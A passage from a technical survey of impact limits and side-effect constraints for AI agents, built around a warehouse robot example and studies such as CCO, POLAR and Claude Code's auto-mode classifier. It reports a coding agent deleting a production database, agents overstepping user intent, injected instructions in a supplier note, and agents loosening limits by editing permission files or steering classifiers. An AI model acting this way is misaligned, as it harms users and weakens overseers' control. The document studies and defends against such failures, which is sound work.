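In the warehouse, the algorithm would return infinity, because even Plan A slightly reduces the value of two later jobs. It is more useful if the operators exclude only plans that exceed a proposed limit. A limit of 10% leaves Plan A as the best plan and lowers task value by 4 points. A limit of 20% lowers it by 2 points, and a limit of 25% doesn't lower it at all. For any limit below 5%, the algorithm returns infinity. The operators can then see how much each limit would reduce task value before they adopt it. For longer plans, deleting single actions is not enough, because the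 loss may depend on the whole sequence.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested their method on two tasks, each with five layouts of a 15 × 15 grid. In the box-pushing task, every action took one unit of time, and pushing the box over a sensitive surface brought a penalty of 5 or 10, depending on the surface. In the driving task, each move cost 2 at low speed and 1 at high speed. Driving fast through a puddle brought a penalty of 5, or 10 if pedestrians were nearby.

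The slack that the algorithm returned was typically within 15% of the expected cost of the task, so avoiding the side effects added fairly little to that cost. The researchers then gave the planner between 40% and 100% of that slack. The average penalty tended to fall as the slack grew, while the cost of the task changed little. An earlier version of the work, *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), reports that extra slack made no difference with some kinds of feedback. An agent cannot make good use of slack to avoid harmful actions if it has not learned which actions are harmful.

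The researchers also made box-pushing layouts in which every route to the goal crossed a sensitive surface. The algorithm returned infinity for these layouts, so they set the slack at 15% by hand. The planner then reduced the harm but could not eliminate it. The 15% figure came from layouts where side effects were avoidable, so it has no particular justification in layouts where they are unavoidable.

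They also warn that the planner uses all of its slack, even for a small improvement. In their example, a slack of 25% of the optimal task value leaves an expected penalty of 3, and a slack of 50% removes it. A planner with the larger slack gives up another 25% of the optimal task value to avoid a penalty smaller than that for one mild splash. They suggest that a future version could show the user the results for several slack values. In the warehouse, the first 2 points of slack reduce the loss from 25% to 20%, and the next 2 reduce it to 5%. An operator who saw only the first reduction might reasonably decide that slack was not worth having.

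### Allowances for single steps

A slack for the whole task does not tell the agent how much performance it may give up at each step. The method that Saisubramanian and colleagues use divides the slack, δ, in this way:

allowance at each state = (1 − γ) × δ

This keeps the total loss within δ, because an agent that gives up the full allowance at every step loses (1 − γ) × δ × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which adds up to δ. But it also prevents the agent from using all the slack at one state. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* gives the example of a robot that can protect a rug by wrapping the box, at a cost of 5. The slack is also 5, which should be enough. With γ at 0.99, however, the allowance at each state is only 0.05, so the robot dirties the rug even if it has a perfect model of the side effects.

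Their alternative applies the slack to the plan as a whole and adds a separate limit on how often each kind of side effect may occur. They compared the two methods in 10,000 simulated runs on 15 × 15 grids, with the limit on side effects set to zero:

| Task | Slack | Runs with side effects, slack divided by state | Runs with side effects, slack for the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-pushing | 15% | 97% | No solution |
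| Box-pushing | 20% | 97% | 0% |
| Box-pushing | 25% | 97% | 0% |
| Driving | 15%, 20% or 25% | 100% | 0.05% |

The older method did no better than ignoring side effects, even with a perfect model of them. Its earlier success came in experiments that are not directly comparable. Those used a γ of 0.95, which allows a twentieth of the slack at each state instead of a hundredth, and their robot could not wrap the box.

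The missing solution at 15% shows that feasibility depends on both the slack and the limit. The operators could keep the 15% slack if they tolerated some dirt, or keep the limit of zero if they accepted a slower robot. In the warehouse, a limit of 10% and an adequate level of 8 are each achievable, but no plan meets both.

A limit on option loss has the same problem if a designer divides it between steps. A 10% limit spread evenly over 50 actions allows a 0.2% loss for each, which would forbid a necessary action that causes a 5% loss, even if the other 49 cause none.

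### When a learning agent misses a feasible policy

The planners above have a model of their surroundings, but an agent that learns by trial and error can fail to find a suitable policy even when one exists. Tercan and Prabhu study thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the value of each action for each objective. The agent keeps the actions that are good enough for the most important objective, then uses the next objective to choose among them. The usual proof that such estimates converge on the right values does not apply, because the equation it relies on does not hold once the objectives are ranked.

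Their example is a maze in which the main objective is to reach a goal and the secondary one is to avoid bad tiles. The agent receives a reward only at the goal, and the threshold equals that reward. If γ is 0.9 and the reward is 1, an action that begins a three-move route to the goal is worth 0.81, which is below the threshold. Every action except the final move falls below it, so the agent ignores the bad tiles and hurries to the goal. Without discounting, every action that leaves the goal reachable is worth 1, so the agent can avoid the bad tiles forever and never reach the goal. Using a slack at each state does not solve this, because a slack large enough to permit one step of delay permits another at the next state.

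Tercan and Prabhu propose a method that adjusts the whole policy directly and tries to improve each objective without making more important ones worse. It can solve mazes that the older method can't, but not reliably. In one maze, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded 90% of the time, and in another only 4 did.

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) is a larger test, a benchmark of six games built on the engine of the video game Doom. The agent sees only the screen, earns rewards for the task and incurs costs for unsafe behaviour. The designers made sure it can always avoid the costs. The table shows the results on the easiest level for PPOLag, a common method that adjusts the penalty weight throughout training to bring costs down to a set budget.

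| Game | What incurs a cost | Reward with the default budget | Reward with zero tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Carrying too much weight | 7.51 | 0.01 |
| Volcanic Venture | Standing on lava | 42.40 | 1.15 |
| Remedy Rush | Picking up poison | 36.37 | 0.01 |
| Collateral Damage | Harming neutral characters | 29.09 | 0.15 |
| Precipice Plunge | Damage from falls | 147.24 | 194.4 |
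| Detonator's Dilemma | Harming itself or neutral characters | 21.49 | 0.03 |

Under zero tolerance, the agent earned almost no reward in five of the six games. The exception was Precipice Plunge, in which it learned to climb down to the bottom of a cave. The agent's average cost also remained above the limit of zero in five games.

The zero-tolerance games also have different rules, so the limit is not the only cause of the collapse. A violation can end the game at once or wipe out the agent's progress. But under these rules, an agent trained on reward alone still earned 18.09 in Remedy Rush, against 0.01 for PPOLag. Tomilin and colleagues attribute the collapse to exploration. An untrained agent makes many mistakes, and when each one is heavily penalized, it learns to avoid acting and so doesn't discover how to do the task safely.

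These agents began with no knowledge of the games, so the result may not carry over to systems that can plan from the start. But it shows that poor task performance is weak evidence that the limit makes the task impossible. A designer who responds by raising the limit may be letting the system reduce other people's options further when the training method is at fault. For future research, Tomilin and colleagues suggest starting training with a generous budget and reducing it to zero. This is the reverse of starting with a strict limit and loosening it, and it makes sense only in a simulator, where early damage does not matter.

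### Asking which changes are acceptable

Sometimes a robot has no acceptable plan given what it knows, but a person could tell it that an apparent side effect is harmless. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that has to turn off a switch in a building with a carpet, several boxes and several doors. The robot assumes that it must not change anything unless the user has said that it may. In this version of the problem, the robot already has a safe plan and asks questions to find a better one.

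*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same researchers, considers the harder case in which every route to the switch affects something that the robot does not know it may change. The robot asks questions, such as whether it may move a particular box, until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. It tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

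The order of the questions affects how many the robot needs to ask. Suppose the only two routes to the switch are crossing the carpet, or moving a box and opening a door, and the user is equally likely to allow or refuse each change. A robot that asks about the carpet first needs 1.75 questions on average, because one "yes" is enough to proceed. If it asks about the box first, it needs 2.25. Refusals for the carpet and the box are enough to prove that no safe plan exists, because they block both routes, so the robot then has no reason to ask about the door.

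Asking the operators corrects the list of what counts without changing the limit. Suppose the warehouse operators tell the robot that nobody will ever need the fourth job again. Of the remaining 30 points, Plan C loses none and Plan B loses 5, or about 17%. Under a 10% limit, the robot can now follow Plan C and cut through the wall, and it should if the answer is right. The protection then depends on whether the answer is right and whether the person who gives it has the authority to do so.

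The robot can ask only about things in its model. If the carpet is not in the model, the robot will walk over it without asking. Lindner and colleagues suggest a less specific trigger, in which the system asks the designer for feedback when its measured impact is high. This could catch a plan that is damaging in many small ways, none of which seems worth asking about, although the person would still need an explanation of what the plan does.

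### Stopping, loosening the limit and changing the surroundings

Asking is one of four possible responses when no plan fits. In the table, the fallen rack again blocks Plan A, and the robot has a limit of 10% and an adequate level of 6.

| Response | What happens in the warehouse | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The robot waits and the crate stays where it is | The task remains undone, and in some settings waiting is itself dangerous |
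| Ask | The operators say which later jobs they can spare | It takes people's time, and they may answer wrongly |
| Change the surroundings | The operators clear the rack, and Plan A becomes possible again | The work costs something and may affect others |
| Loosen the limit | At 20%, the robot pushes the shelves aside | The operators lose a fifth of the later value |

In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 method, the robot stops once it has proved that no safe plan exists. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider this unsuitable when users expect the agent to finish its task while keeping the harm low. Whether the robot should stop depends on the harm. It should rarely abandon a delivery to avoid dirtying a rug, but it should abandon one to avoid making a hole in a load-bearing wall.

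If a specification has several limits, the designer can also rank them in advance. Tercan and Prabhu describe a procedure that starts with the most important limit and keeps adding the next one until no policy satisfies them all. This drops the least important limits first, so nobody has to choose among them under pressure.

Side effects can also be reduced by changing the agent's surroundings, which most research on side effects takes as fixed. Saisubramanian and colleagues propose a method in which the agent demonstrates how it would do the task, and a person chooses a modification to the surroundings by comparing its cost with the reduction in harm. In a version of the box-pushing task, the penalty for pushing the box over a rug or knocking over a vase was 5. The 24 possible modifications included moving the vase, at a cost of 1, removing the rug, at 0.4 per unit of area, and adding a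 protective sheet, at 0.2 per unit. After at most five demonstrations, the method found a modification that avoided the side effects without slowing the robot. It also worked in layouts where the robot could not have avoided the side effects by itself.

The driving version gave more mixed results. The modifications included filling potholes and lowering the speed limit. The car could take up to 25% longer. The method eliminated side effects after ten demonstrations when it considered every modification, but only reduced them when it considered four. The researchers note that a permanent change may interfere with later tasks or with other agents.

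It can also hide a loss. If the operators knock the hole in the wall themselves so that the robot can drive through, the robot's own measured loss is zero, but the fourth job is just as impossible as under Plan C. The operators should therefore count the losses from the modification and the plan together against the same limit.

### Whether a feasible limit still protects anything

If the operators always loosened the limit until the task fit, the robot would never refuse a task. The limit would be 5% on a normal day, 20% when the rack fell, and 25% if someone had also bolted the shelves to the floor. If the only way to deliver the crate were to demolish the warehouse, the limit would be 100%.

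A limit like this still prevents needless damage. With all three plans available and an adequate level of 6, the robot loses 5% instead of 25%. This is useful because many side effects in the experiments are needless, as when the robot could have walked round the vase. But the limit doesn't prevent damage that the task requires, because it has become a slack rule, under which the robot chooses the least harmful adequate plan, however harmful that plan is.

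The objection therefore shows that the operators should not rely on the tightest feasible limit alone, but they can still use it for each task below a ceiling. They can set the ceiling before considering any particular task, based on the losses they would refuse for any delivery and on the distance to catastrophic plans. With a ceiling of 22%, the robot goes round on a normal day and pushes the shelves aside when the rack falls. When the shelves are also bolted down, the tightest feasible limit of 25% exceeds the ceiling, so the robot has to stop, ask, or wait for someone to clear the way.

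The ceiling must be able to block tasks that people want, and sometimes it will. If it never blocks anything, either all the tasks are mild or the ceiling is too high. Operators can find out which by giving a simulated robot a job they would want it to refuse.

Operators should also fix the adequate task value in advance. Raising it from 6 to 10 raises the tightest feasible limit from 5% to 25%, though the change can look like a demand for better service. When no plan can meet both the adequate value and the limit, lowering the value is often better than loosening the limit. For example, an operator who wanted a task value of 8 under a 10% limit could accept 6 and keep the limit.

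Any exception should also end when the task that needed it ends, because losses compound across tasks. If the operators raise the limit to 20% for the day of the fallen rack and forget to lower it, ten later tasks could leave only about 11% of the options (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107).

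## Limits that vary with context and are corrected from experience

The warehouse operators chose their 22% ceiling for one building. Elsewhere, the same ceiling can rule out every action or almost none, even with the same measure and unit.

### Dangerous inaction and sensitive surroundings

Doing nothing is a poor baseline for a system that has to keep controlling something, such as a car on a motorway. Lindner and colleagues point out that measuring from the moment the system took over does not help if a human driver handed it a moving car.

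Suppose doing nothing would leave the passengers with 2 of their 40 points of later value, while steering normally would preserve all 40. If the measure counts all change, steering changes the total by 38 points, which is 19 times what remains after doing nothing, so a limit of 10% would forbid it. If the measure counts only losses, even swerving into a ditch scores zero if it leaves 3 points, because doing nothing would leave only 2. Changing the limit doesn't solve either problem. The designers need to compare actions with something other than doing nothing, such as slowing down in lane. Lindner and colleagues regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem.

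Predictions can make ordinary actions look dangerous too. AUP predicts an action's effects by assuming that the agent does nothing afterwards. As Lindner and colleagues note, an agent considering a jump then cannot plan its landing. Similarly, a self-driving car considering a lane change could not plan to straighten up.

Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, such as moving, which many tasks need, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. A limit that blocks only atypical actions interferes little with normal work. But in some sensitive environments, even ordinary movement has large measured effects. A strict limit then stops the agent, while a loose one may allow real damage along with the harmless disturbance.

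For example, a robot driving through a crowded loading bay might reduce later value by 12%, because people have to change their routes, while driving down a quiet aisle reduces it by 1%. A 10% limit prevents the robot from driving through the bay. A 22% limit allows it to work there, but also allows it to push shelves aside in the aisle, which reduces later value by 20%. Better predictions can make this problem worse, because a system that predicts more of a movement's small consequences also counts more of them.

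Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, found a similar difference between settings for software agents. Their system looks for a sequence of actions that would undo what a customer-service agent is about to do, and scores the sequence by its weakest step, from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (fully reversible). It blocks the agent's action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. The table covers the 996 logged decisions with at least one candidate sequence to score, and shows how often at least one candidate met various cutoffs.

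| Cutoff | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 36.6% | 100% | 98.7% |
| 0.90 | 17.6% | 48.9% | 98.7% |

A cutoff of 0.80 is severe for the airline but has almost no effect on these telecom decisions. Across six models and three businesses, the system raised average task reward in 8 of the 18 combinations. In retail, one model's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The system often blocked this model from processing returns of delivered goods, which customers may legitimately request. A rule based on reversibility alone can therefore block what the user wants.

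The airline results were better for the weaker models, but they are not good evidence for the score itself. In a separate test, a version that blocked nearly every change improved reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system, so the benefit may have come from general caution. Also, reward measures whether the agent did its task, not how much harm it avoided.

### A limit for each context

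Instead of one number, a specification can contain a function:

a plan passes if impact ≤ τ(context)

The context can include where the effects occur, what is at stake, whether anyone can reverse them and what the task authorizes. The warehouse operators might write the following rules, with figures again made up for illustration:

| Context | Limit |
|---|---|
| Quiet aisle at night, when staff can put things back by morning | 20% |
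| The same aisle during working hours | 10% |
| Storage area shared with another company | 5% |
| Any change to the building's structure | 0%, unless the operators have approved that change |

At night the robot may push the shelves aside, but during the day it has to go around them. Cutting through the wall needs explicit approval at any hour.

A good measure should already give the same act a higher score in a busier place. If it counts the other company's lost options in full, a lower limit in the shared area counts them twice. The operators have a better reason to vary the limit if the measure leaves something out, such as people whose needs they don't know. The limit can also reflect authorization, which changes what the robot may do without changing the loss.

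The robot also has to obey whichever limit applies. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies systems that must remain safe when someone chooses the threshold from a range of candidates. A plan that starts at 7.55 a.m. under the night limit may still be running when the day shift arrives at eight. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses such changes by generating constraints from the predicted context, since constraints fixed at design time may no longer be valid.

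### Permissions that depend on whether an action can be undone

Software agents already have rules of this kind, though most grant or withhold permission instead of setting a number. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a default rule for each of their five classes:

| What recovery requires | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because nothing changed | Act |
| Restoring a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify the user |
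| A further action with a known, bounded cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| A person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask each time |
| Recovery is impossible | Never act without explicit authorization |

The budget in the third row comes closest to a numerical limit. It covers only actions whose cost of repair is known, so it doesn't require assigning a cost to irreversible harm.

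The class depends on the details of the action as well as the tool. If the operators save a copy of a private file before the agent edits it, the edit may count as restorable. If saving fails, the stricter class applies. Closing a browser tab has no fixed class either. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened closed tabs, Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered an unsaved draft from a rich-text editor.

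Developers, users and other models can all help to classify an action. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the developer marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, scrolling never does, and a language model judges uncertain cases such as clicking a button. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend themselves, classifies a tool by the weakest guarantee that its effects can be undone. It relaxes this classification if a person has issued a token that restricts what the tool can reach. The agent can then publish code to a named destination even though nobody can undo the publication. The same kind of authorization could let an agent process the retail returns that Kang and colleagues' system blocked.

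Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how its coding agent, Claude Code, combines several of these considerations in three tiers. Read-only tools can run freely, and so can edits inside the project directory, because the user can review those edits through version control. A separate language-model classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project. It looks for actions that destroy data, weaken security or affect other people's resources, and checks whether the user authorized them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds that the classifier checks where code is going, because sending it to a public repository may be a leak even when sending it to the team's private one may be routine.

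Strict rules for irreversible actions might interrupt relatively little work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, of nearly a million sampled tool calls, about 0.8% appeared irreversible and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard. But a model classified each call in isolation, so it could miss harm that builds up over several calls.

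### Misjudging the context

In April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to Tom's Hardware, it deleted the company's production database and backups with a single command, in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. A loose limit would have been reasonable for staging, but the command took effect outside it. The limit therefore has to depend on where an action takes effect rather than on where the agent is supposed to be working.

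In Anthropic's tests, its classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" proposed code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the history of those changes.

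A classifier can also judge each action correctly in isolation but miss their combined effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send only summary totals to an auditor. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note interfere with its work, and it then asks to send report.csv. Nothing in the request shows that sending this file would violate the original instruction.

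Waghmare and Sufi address part of this problem by tracking whether the agent has read data during the session. Once it has, any call that could send data out moves to the strictest class, unless its destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to recorded runs, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. The rule would have required approval for that action in all 29 cases, compared with 18 for a rule that only distinguishes reading from writing. It added nine approval requests across 1,209 ordinary runs. All 11 extra cases depended on treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data, so the result provides little evidence about other kinds of attack.

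The usual rule for uncertain cases is to apply the strictest limit. Waghmare and Sufi's system, for example, treats any call it does not recognize as irreversible. Anthropic's figures for a two-stage classifier show the downside of this kind of caution. The fast first stage is instructed to block when unsure, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one blocks.

| Classifier | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
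|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

The second stage cuts wrongly blocked actions to about a twentieth but lets through more than twice as many harmful ones. Anthropic uses both stages. A blocked agent can look for a safer method, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

Asking a person for approval more often does not necessarily make the rule stricter. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use a coding agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Even so,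 a rule that asks a person about every doubtful action may make that person less likely to catch the dangerous ones.

The strictest limit also has to leave a safe action available. If a self-driving car cannot determine whether it is on a motorway or in a car park, a limit of zero side effects, measured against doing nothing, could make it stop steering. Slowing down under control would be better.

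### Moving into a more permissive context

If the limit is higher when nobody is in the aisle, the robot has a reason to block the door to keep people out. Similarly, a software agent could loosen its limits by editing the file that contains its permissions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, lets agents edit the user's project files freely but normally requires approval for writes elsewhere in the home directory, because those writes could change the agent's permission settings. Claude Code's default rules also block changes to its permission settings.

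Anthropic's auto mode suspends permissions that would let the agent run any Python program, because the agent could put a forbidden command inside a program. It also hides the agent's explanations from the classifier, so that they cannot affect whether the classifier labels an action as safe.

In the warehouse, the operators could judge any action that changes the context by the stricter of the limits that apply before and after it. Blocking the door would then have to meet the daytime limit. This rule resembles TurnTrout's penalty for raising the unit of impact and has a similar drawback, because the robot may have good reasons to change the context. For example, the daytime limit could stop the robot from closing a fire door during an alarm.

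Formal guarantees also depend on judging the context correctly. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) describes a method that sets a local threshold from the remaining safety budget and uses the detected and predicted context to build its constraints. Its safety argument assumes that detection and prediction are accurate enough. When the context is likely to change faster than the agent can adapt, the method becomes more conservative.

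### Adjusting the penalty after each loss

All these rules require someone to anticipate the contexts. Another approach is to observe what goes wrong and adjust the limits. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) has the agent estimate unknown thresholds from its interactions with the environment. This makes sense when there is a threshold to discover, such as the load a floor can bear, but the acceptable amount of option loss is partly a matter of choice.

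William Overman and Mohsen Bayati leave that choice to people and adjust the penalty weight instead. They introduced their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), in May 2026 in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. An agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility, U. Other models or formulas, the "overseers", also score each action. The penalty has the same form as AUP's, without the scaling term:

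penalty(a) = Σᵢ | qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(fallback) |

Here qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and the fallback is a conservative action that is always available. The system chooses the action with the highest value of U − λ × penalty. After observing the loss, a number from 0 to 1, it updates the weight:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − α)

α is the target for the average loss, and η controls the size of each adjustment. If every loss is either 0 or 1, α is a violation rate. With α and η both at 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a step without one lowers it by 0.01, so nine clean steps cancel one violation.

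In the warehouse, let the fallback be Plan A, and let the four overseers report the value of the four later jobs. Plan B's scores differ from Plan A's by 6 points in total, and Plan C's differ by 10. Plan C has a score of 10 − 10λ and Plan A has a score of 6, so the robot cuts through the wall while λ is below 0.4 and goes round otherwise. Suppose that the operators repair the wall every night, count each hole as a loss of 1, and accept a hole on one day in ten. If λ starts at 0.25, the robot behaves as follows:

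| Day | λ at the start of the day | Plan | Loss | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | C | 1 | +0.09 |
| 2 | 0.34 | C | 1 | +0.09 |
| 3–6 | 0.43 falling to 0.40 | A | 0 | −0.01 a day |
| 7 | 0.39 | C | 1 | +0.09 |
| 8–16 | 0.48 falling to 0.40 | A | 0 | −0.01 a day |
| 17 | 0.39 | C | 1 | +0.09 |

From then on, the robot goes round the wall for nine days and cuts through it on the tenth, because each day it goes round lowers the weight. The target works as an allowance, which the robot uses whenever the harmful plan offers enough task value.

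### The guarantee and its assumptions

Overman and Bayati prove that after n steps:

average loss ≤ α + ( (λ̄ − λ₀) ÷ η + 1 ) ÷ n

λ₀ is the starting weight, and λ̄ is a weight at which the system always chooses the fallback. The proof has two main steps:

1. Adding up all the updates shows that the average loss equals α + (final λ − λ₀) ÷ (η × n).
2. Once λ reaches λ̄, the system chooses the fallback, the loss is zero and λ falls. It can therefore never exceed λ̄ by more than one adjustment, η.

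In the warehouse, λ̄ is 0.4, so the bound is 10% plus 2.5 ÷ n. After 100 days the bound is 12.5%, and the robot has made 12 holes. The result does not require the days to resemble one another or follow any probability distribution, so it holds even if someone chooses the situations to cause trouble.

It requires a fallback with no loss in every situation, so the designers would still have to find one for the motorway. The penalty must also be above zero for every other action. If all the overseers gave Plan C the same scores as Plan A, no weight could make the robot prefer Plan A. If the scores differed only slightly, the correction would take longer. For example, if Plan C's penalty were 1 instead of 10, λ would have to reach 4, and the robot would make a hole on each of the first 42 days. The proof also assumes finite numbers of situations and actions, and a starting weight no more than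 one adjustment above λ̄.

The system must also observe each loss. Overman and Bayati extend the proof to delayed reports, which add a term that shrinks with time, and to random errors that average out. Consistent errors are more serious. If the operators noticed only half the holes, the robot could make holes on about 20% of days while the recorded rate stayed near 10%.

The same kind of update could adjust a limit instead of a penalty weight. CCO builds on conformal decision theory, a framework for adjusting decision rules after observed losses. The framework requires only that a sufficiently strict rule be safe. A limit of zero on the penalty meets this requirement if the fallback is the only option with a penalty of zero. Suppose the limit starts at 10 points, falls by 0.9 after each day with a hole and rises by 0.1 after each day without one. The robot would still make a hole every tenth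 day, but on the other nine it would push the shelves aside, with a task value of 8 instead of 6. As before, a limit can select Plan B when no penalty weight can.

### Results in text games

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games in which a player may gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. At each step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated about five available actions from 0 to 10 for their expected value in the game. Five overseers, all using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In separate calls, Sonnet counted ethical violations in 13 categories. The fallback was the action with the fewest violations.

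The loss counts only avoidable violations:

loss = violations of the chosen action − fewest violations of any available action

If every option involves at least one lie, telling one lie has a loss of 0, and an option with two violations has a loss of 1. The fallback has zero loss by definition. Like the tightest feasible limit in the warehouse, this loss measures only avoidable harm, so an agent could be forced into a serious violation at every step of a story and still have a loss of zero. The loss can also exceed 1 when an action has several extra violations, which is outside the range assumed in the theorem.

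In each of two games, the researchers ran every setting ten times for 100 steps, starting with λ = 0 and η = 0.1. The table shows average rates and rewards.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| CCO, target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| CCO, target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
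| CCO, target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The rates came fairly close to the targets. Overman and Bayati attribute the excess at the 5% target in the first game to the short runs, which ended before the extra term in the bound had disappeared. In that game, the highest weight during a run averaged 0.82 at the 5% target and 0.49 at the 15% target, so different targets needed quite different weights.

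The 15% target did not reduce reward on average in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, but it reduced reward by about a fifth in *Pendragon Rising*. The first result therefore does not show that violations can generally be avoided without losing reward. Sonnet both rated the actions and counted the violations, so the reported rates would omit any violations it consistently failed to recognize.

In a separate coding experiment, targets of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% gave realized rates of 1.3%, 5.0%, 9.7% and 17.0%.

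### A comparison with a fixed penalty

Overman and Bayati also compared CCO with AUP in a world that changes with the seasons. An agent crosses a 10 by 12 grid towards a goal. Eight species live on the grid, common in summer and sparse in winter, over a cycle of 50 steps. The fallback is to stay still. Each overseer reports the attainable utility of protecting one species, as in the original AUP. The loss is 1 if the agent enters a cell with any number of animals in it.

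The AUP agent had a fixed weight of 0.2, and CCO had a target of 22.5%. In five runs of 1,000 steps each, their violation rates were almost equal, at 22.5% for AUP and 22.9% for CCO. CCO earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for AUP, and its violation rate varied much less between runs. The researchers also ran both agents for 70 steps from identical summer and winter starting points:

| Season and method | Total harm to animals | Longest wait, in steps | Cells visited |
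|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, AUP | 88 | 24 | 34 |
| Summer, CCO | 61 | 14 | 24 |
| Winter, AUP | 19 | 33 | 19 |
| Winter, CCO | 55 | 12 | 36 |

CCO did less harm in summer and explored more in winter, when AUP was often stuck waiting. Overman and Bayati consider the extra winter harm a good trade-off because there are fewer animals in each cell. But over both short runs, CCO did slightly more harm than AUP, 116 compared with 107. CCO controls how often a violation occurs, and a step that harms one animal counts the same as a step that harms ten. The fixed version of AUP had no scaling term, so the experiment does not show how well AUP would have adapted with one.

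### What calibration leaves open

CCO requires choosing α instead of tuning λ by hand. Like a limit, α is easier to discuss than a penalty weight, but the method can't determine which value is acceptable. It also takes the definition of a loss as given. If the warehouse operators counted displaced shelves as well as holes, the same α would permit fewer holes.

The target suits frequent, repairable losses best. With α at 1%, an agent that takes 10,000 actions may cause about 100 violations in the long run. That may be tolerable for misplaced files but not for deleted production databases. The system raises the weight λ only after a loss, and a long period without accidents lowers it further. Unless the designer stops λ at zero, as Overman and Bayati did in the coding experiment, it can become negative and reward the agent for departing from the fallback.

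Overman and Bayati acknowledge that CCO is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and say it should complement monitoring of individual actions. The operators could use CCO to control how often the robot leaves shelves out of place, while a separate rule forbids the robot to cut through the wall without their approval.

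## Allowing for chance and for error in the measurement

The warehouse tables give each plan a single, certain loss. In practice, a limit has to allow for chance, because a shelf the robot pushes may stay upright or fall over, and for error, because the model that estimates the loss in either case may be wrong.

### Two numbers instead of one

When a plan's outcome is uncertain, "at most 20%" could mean always, usually or on average. "Always" would forbid almost everything, because nearly any plan has some tiny chance of ending in disaster. A usable limit therefore needs a second number, δ, the probability with which the loss may exceed τ:

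P( loss ≤ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

With τ at 20% and δ at 1%, a plan must have at least a 99% chance of losing no more than 20% of the later value if the robot carries it out. The verifier calculates the loss for each way events could go, then adds up the probabilities of those in which the loss exceeds 20%. The permissible set for this total runs from 0 to δ. Unlike the long-run violation rate α, δ applies to each plan before the robot carries it out.

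With only one pair of numbers, all losses beyond τ count the same, whether they are 21% or 100%. A specification can therefore contain several pairs, such as at most a 10% chance of losing more than 20% and at most a 0.1% chance of losing more than 50%. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a version for whole societies, the "societal risk curve", which limits how often harmful events of each size may happen per year.

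### Limits on the average

Partly for convenience, much research on constrained planning instead limits the expected loss, which is the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Lu and Yi (2026) point out in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that a planner that knows how its surroundings behave can handle such a limit with linear programming, a standard technique. A limit on the probability of a large loss is harder to handle because it depends on whole sequences of events.

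But a limit on expected loss can still allow frequent damage. Suppose the warehouse operators set the limit at 20%, and the robot chooses Plan A a quarter of the time and Plan C three quarters of the time. Its expected loss is ¼ × 5% + ¾ × 25% = 20%, and its expected task value is ¼ × 6 + ¾ × 10 = 9. This mixture meets the limit and has a higher expected task value than Plan B, yet three times out of four the robot cuts through the wall and destroys the fourth job entirely.

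| What the robot does | Expected task value | Expected loss | Chance of losing more than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 8 | 20% | 0% |
| A 25% of the time, C 75% | 9 | 20% | 75% |
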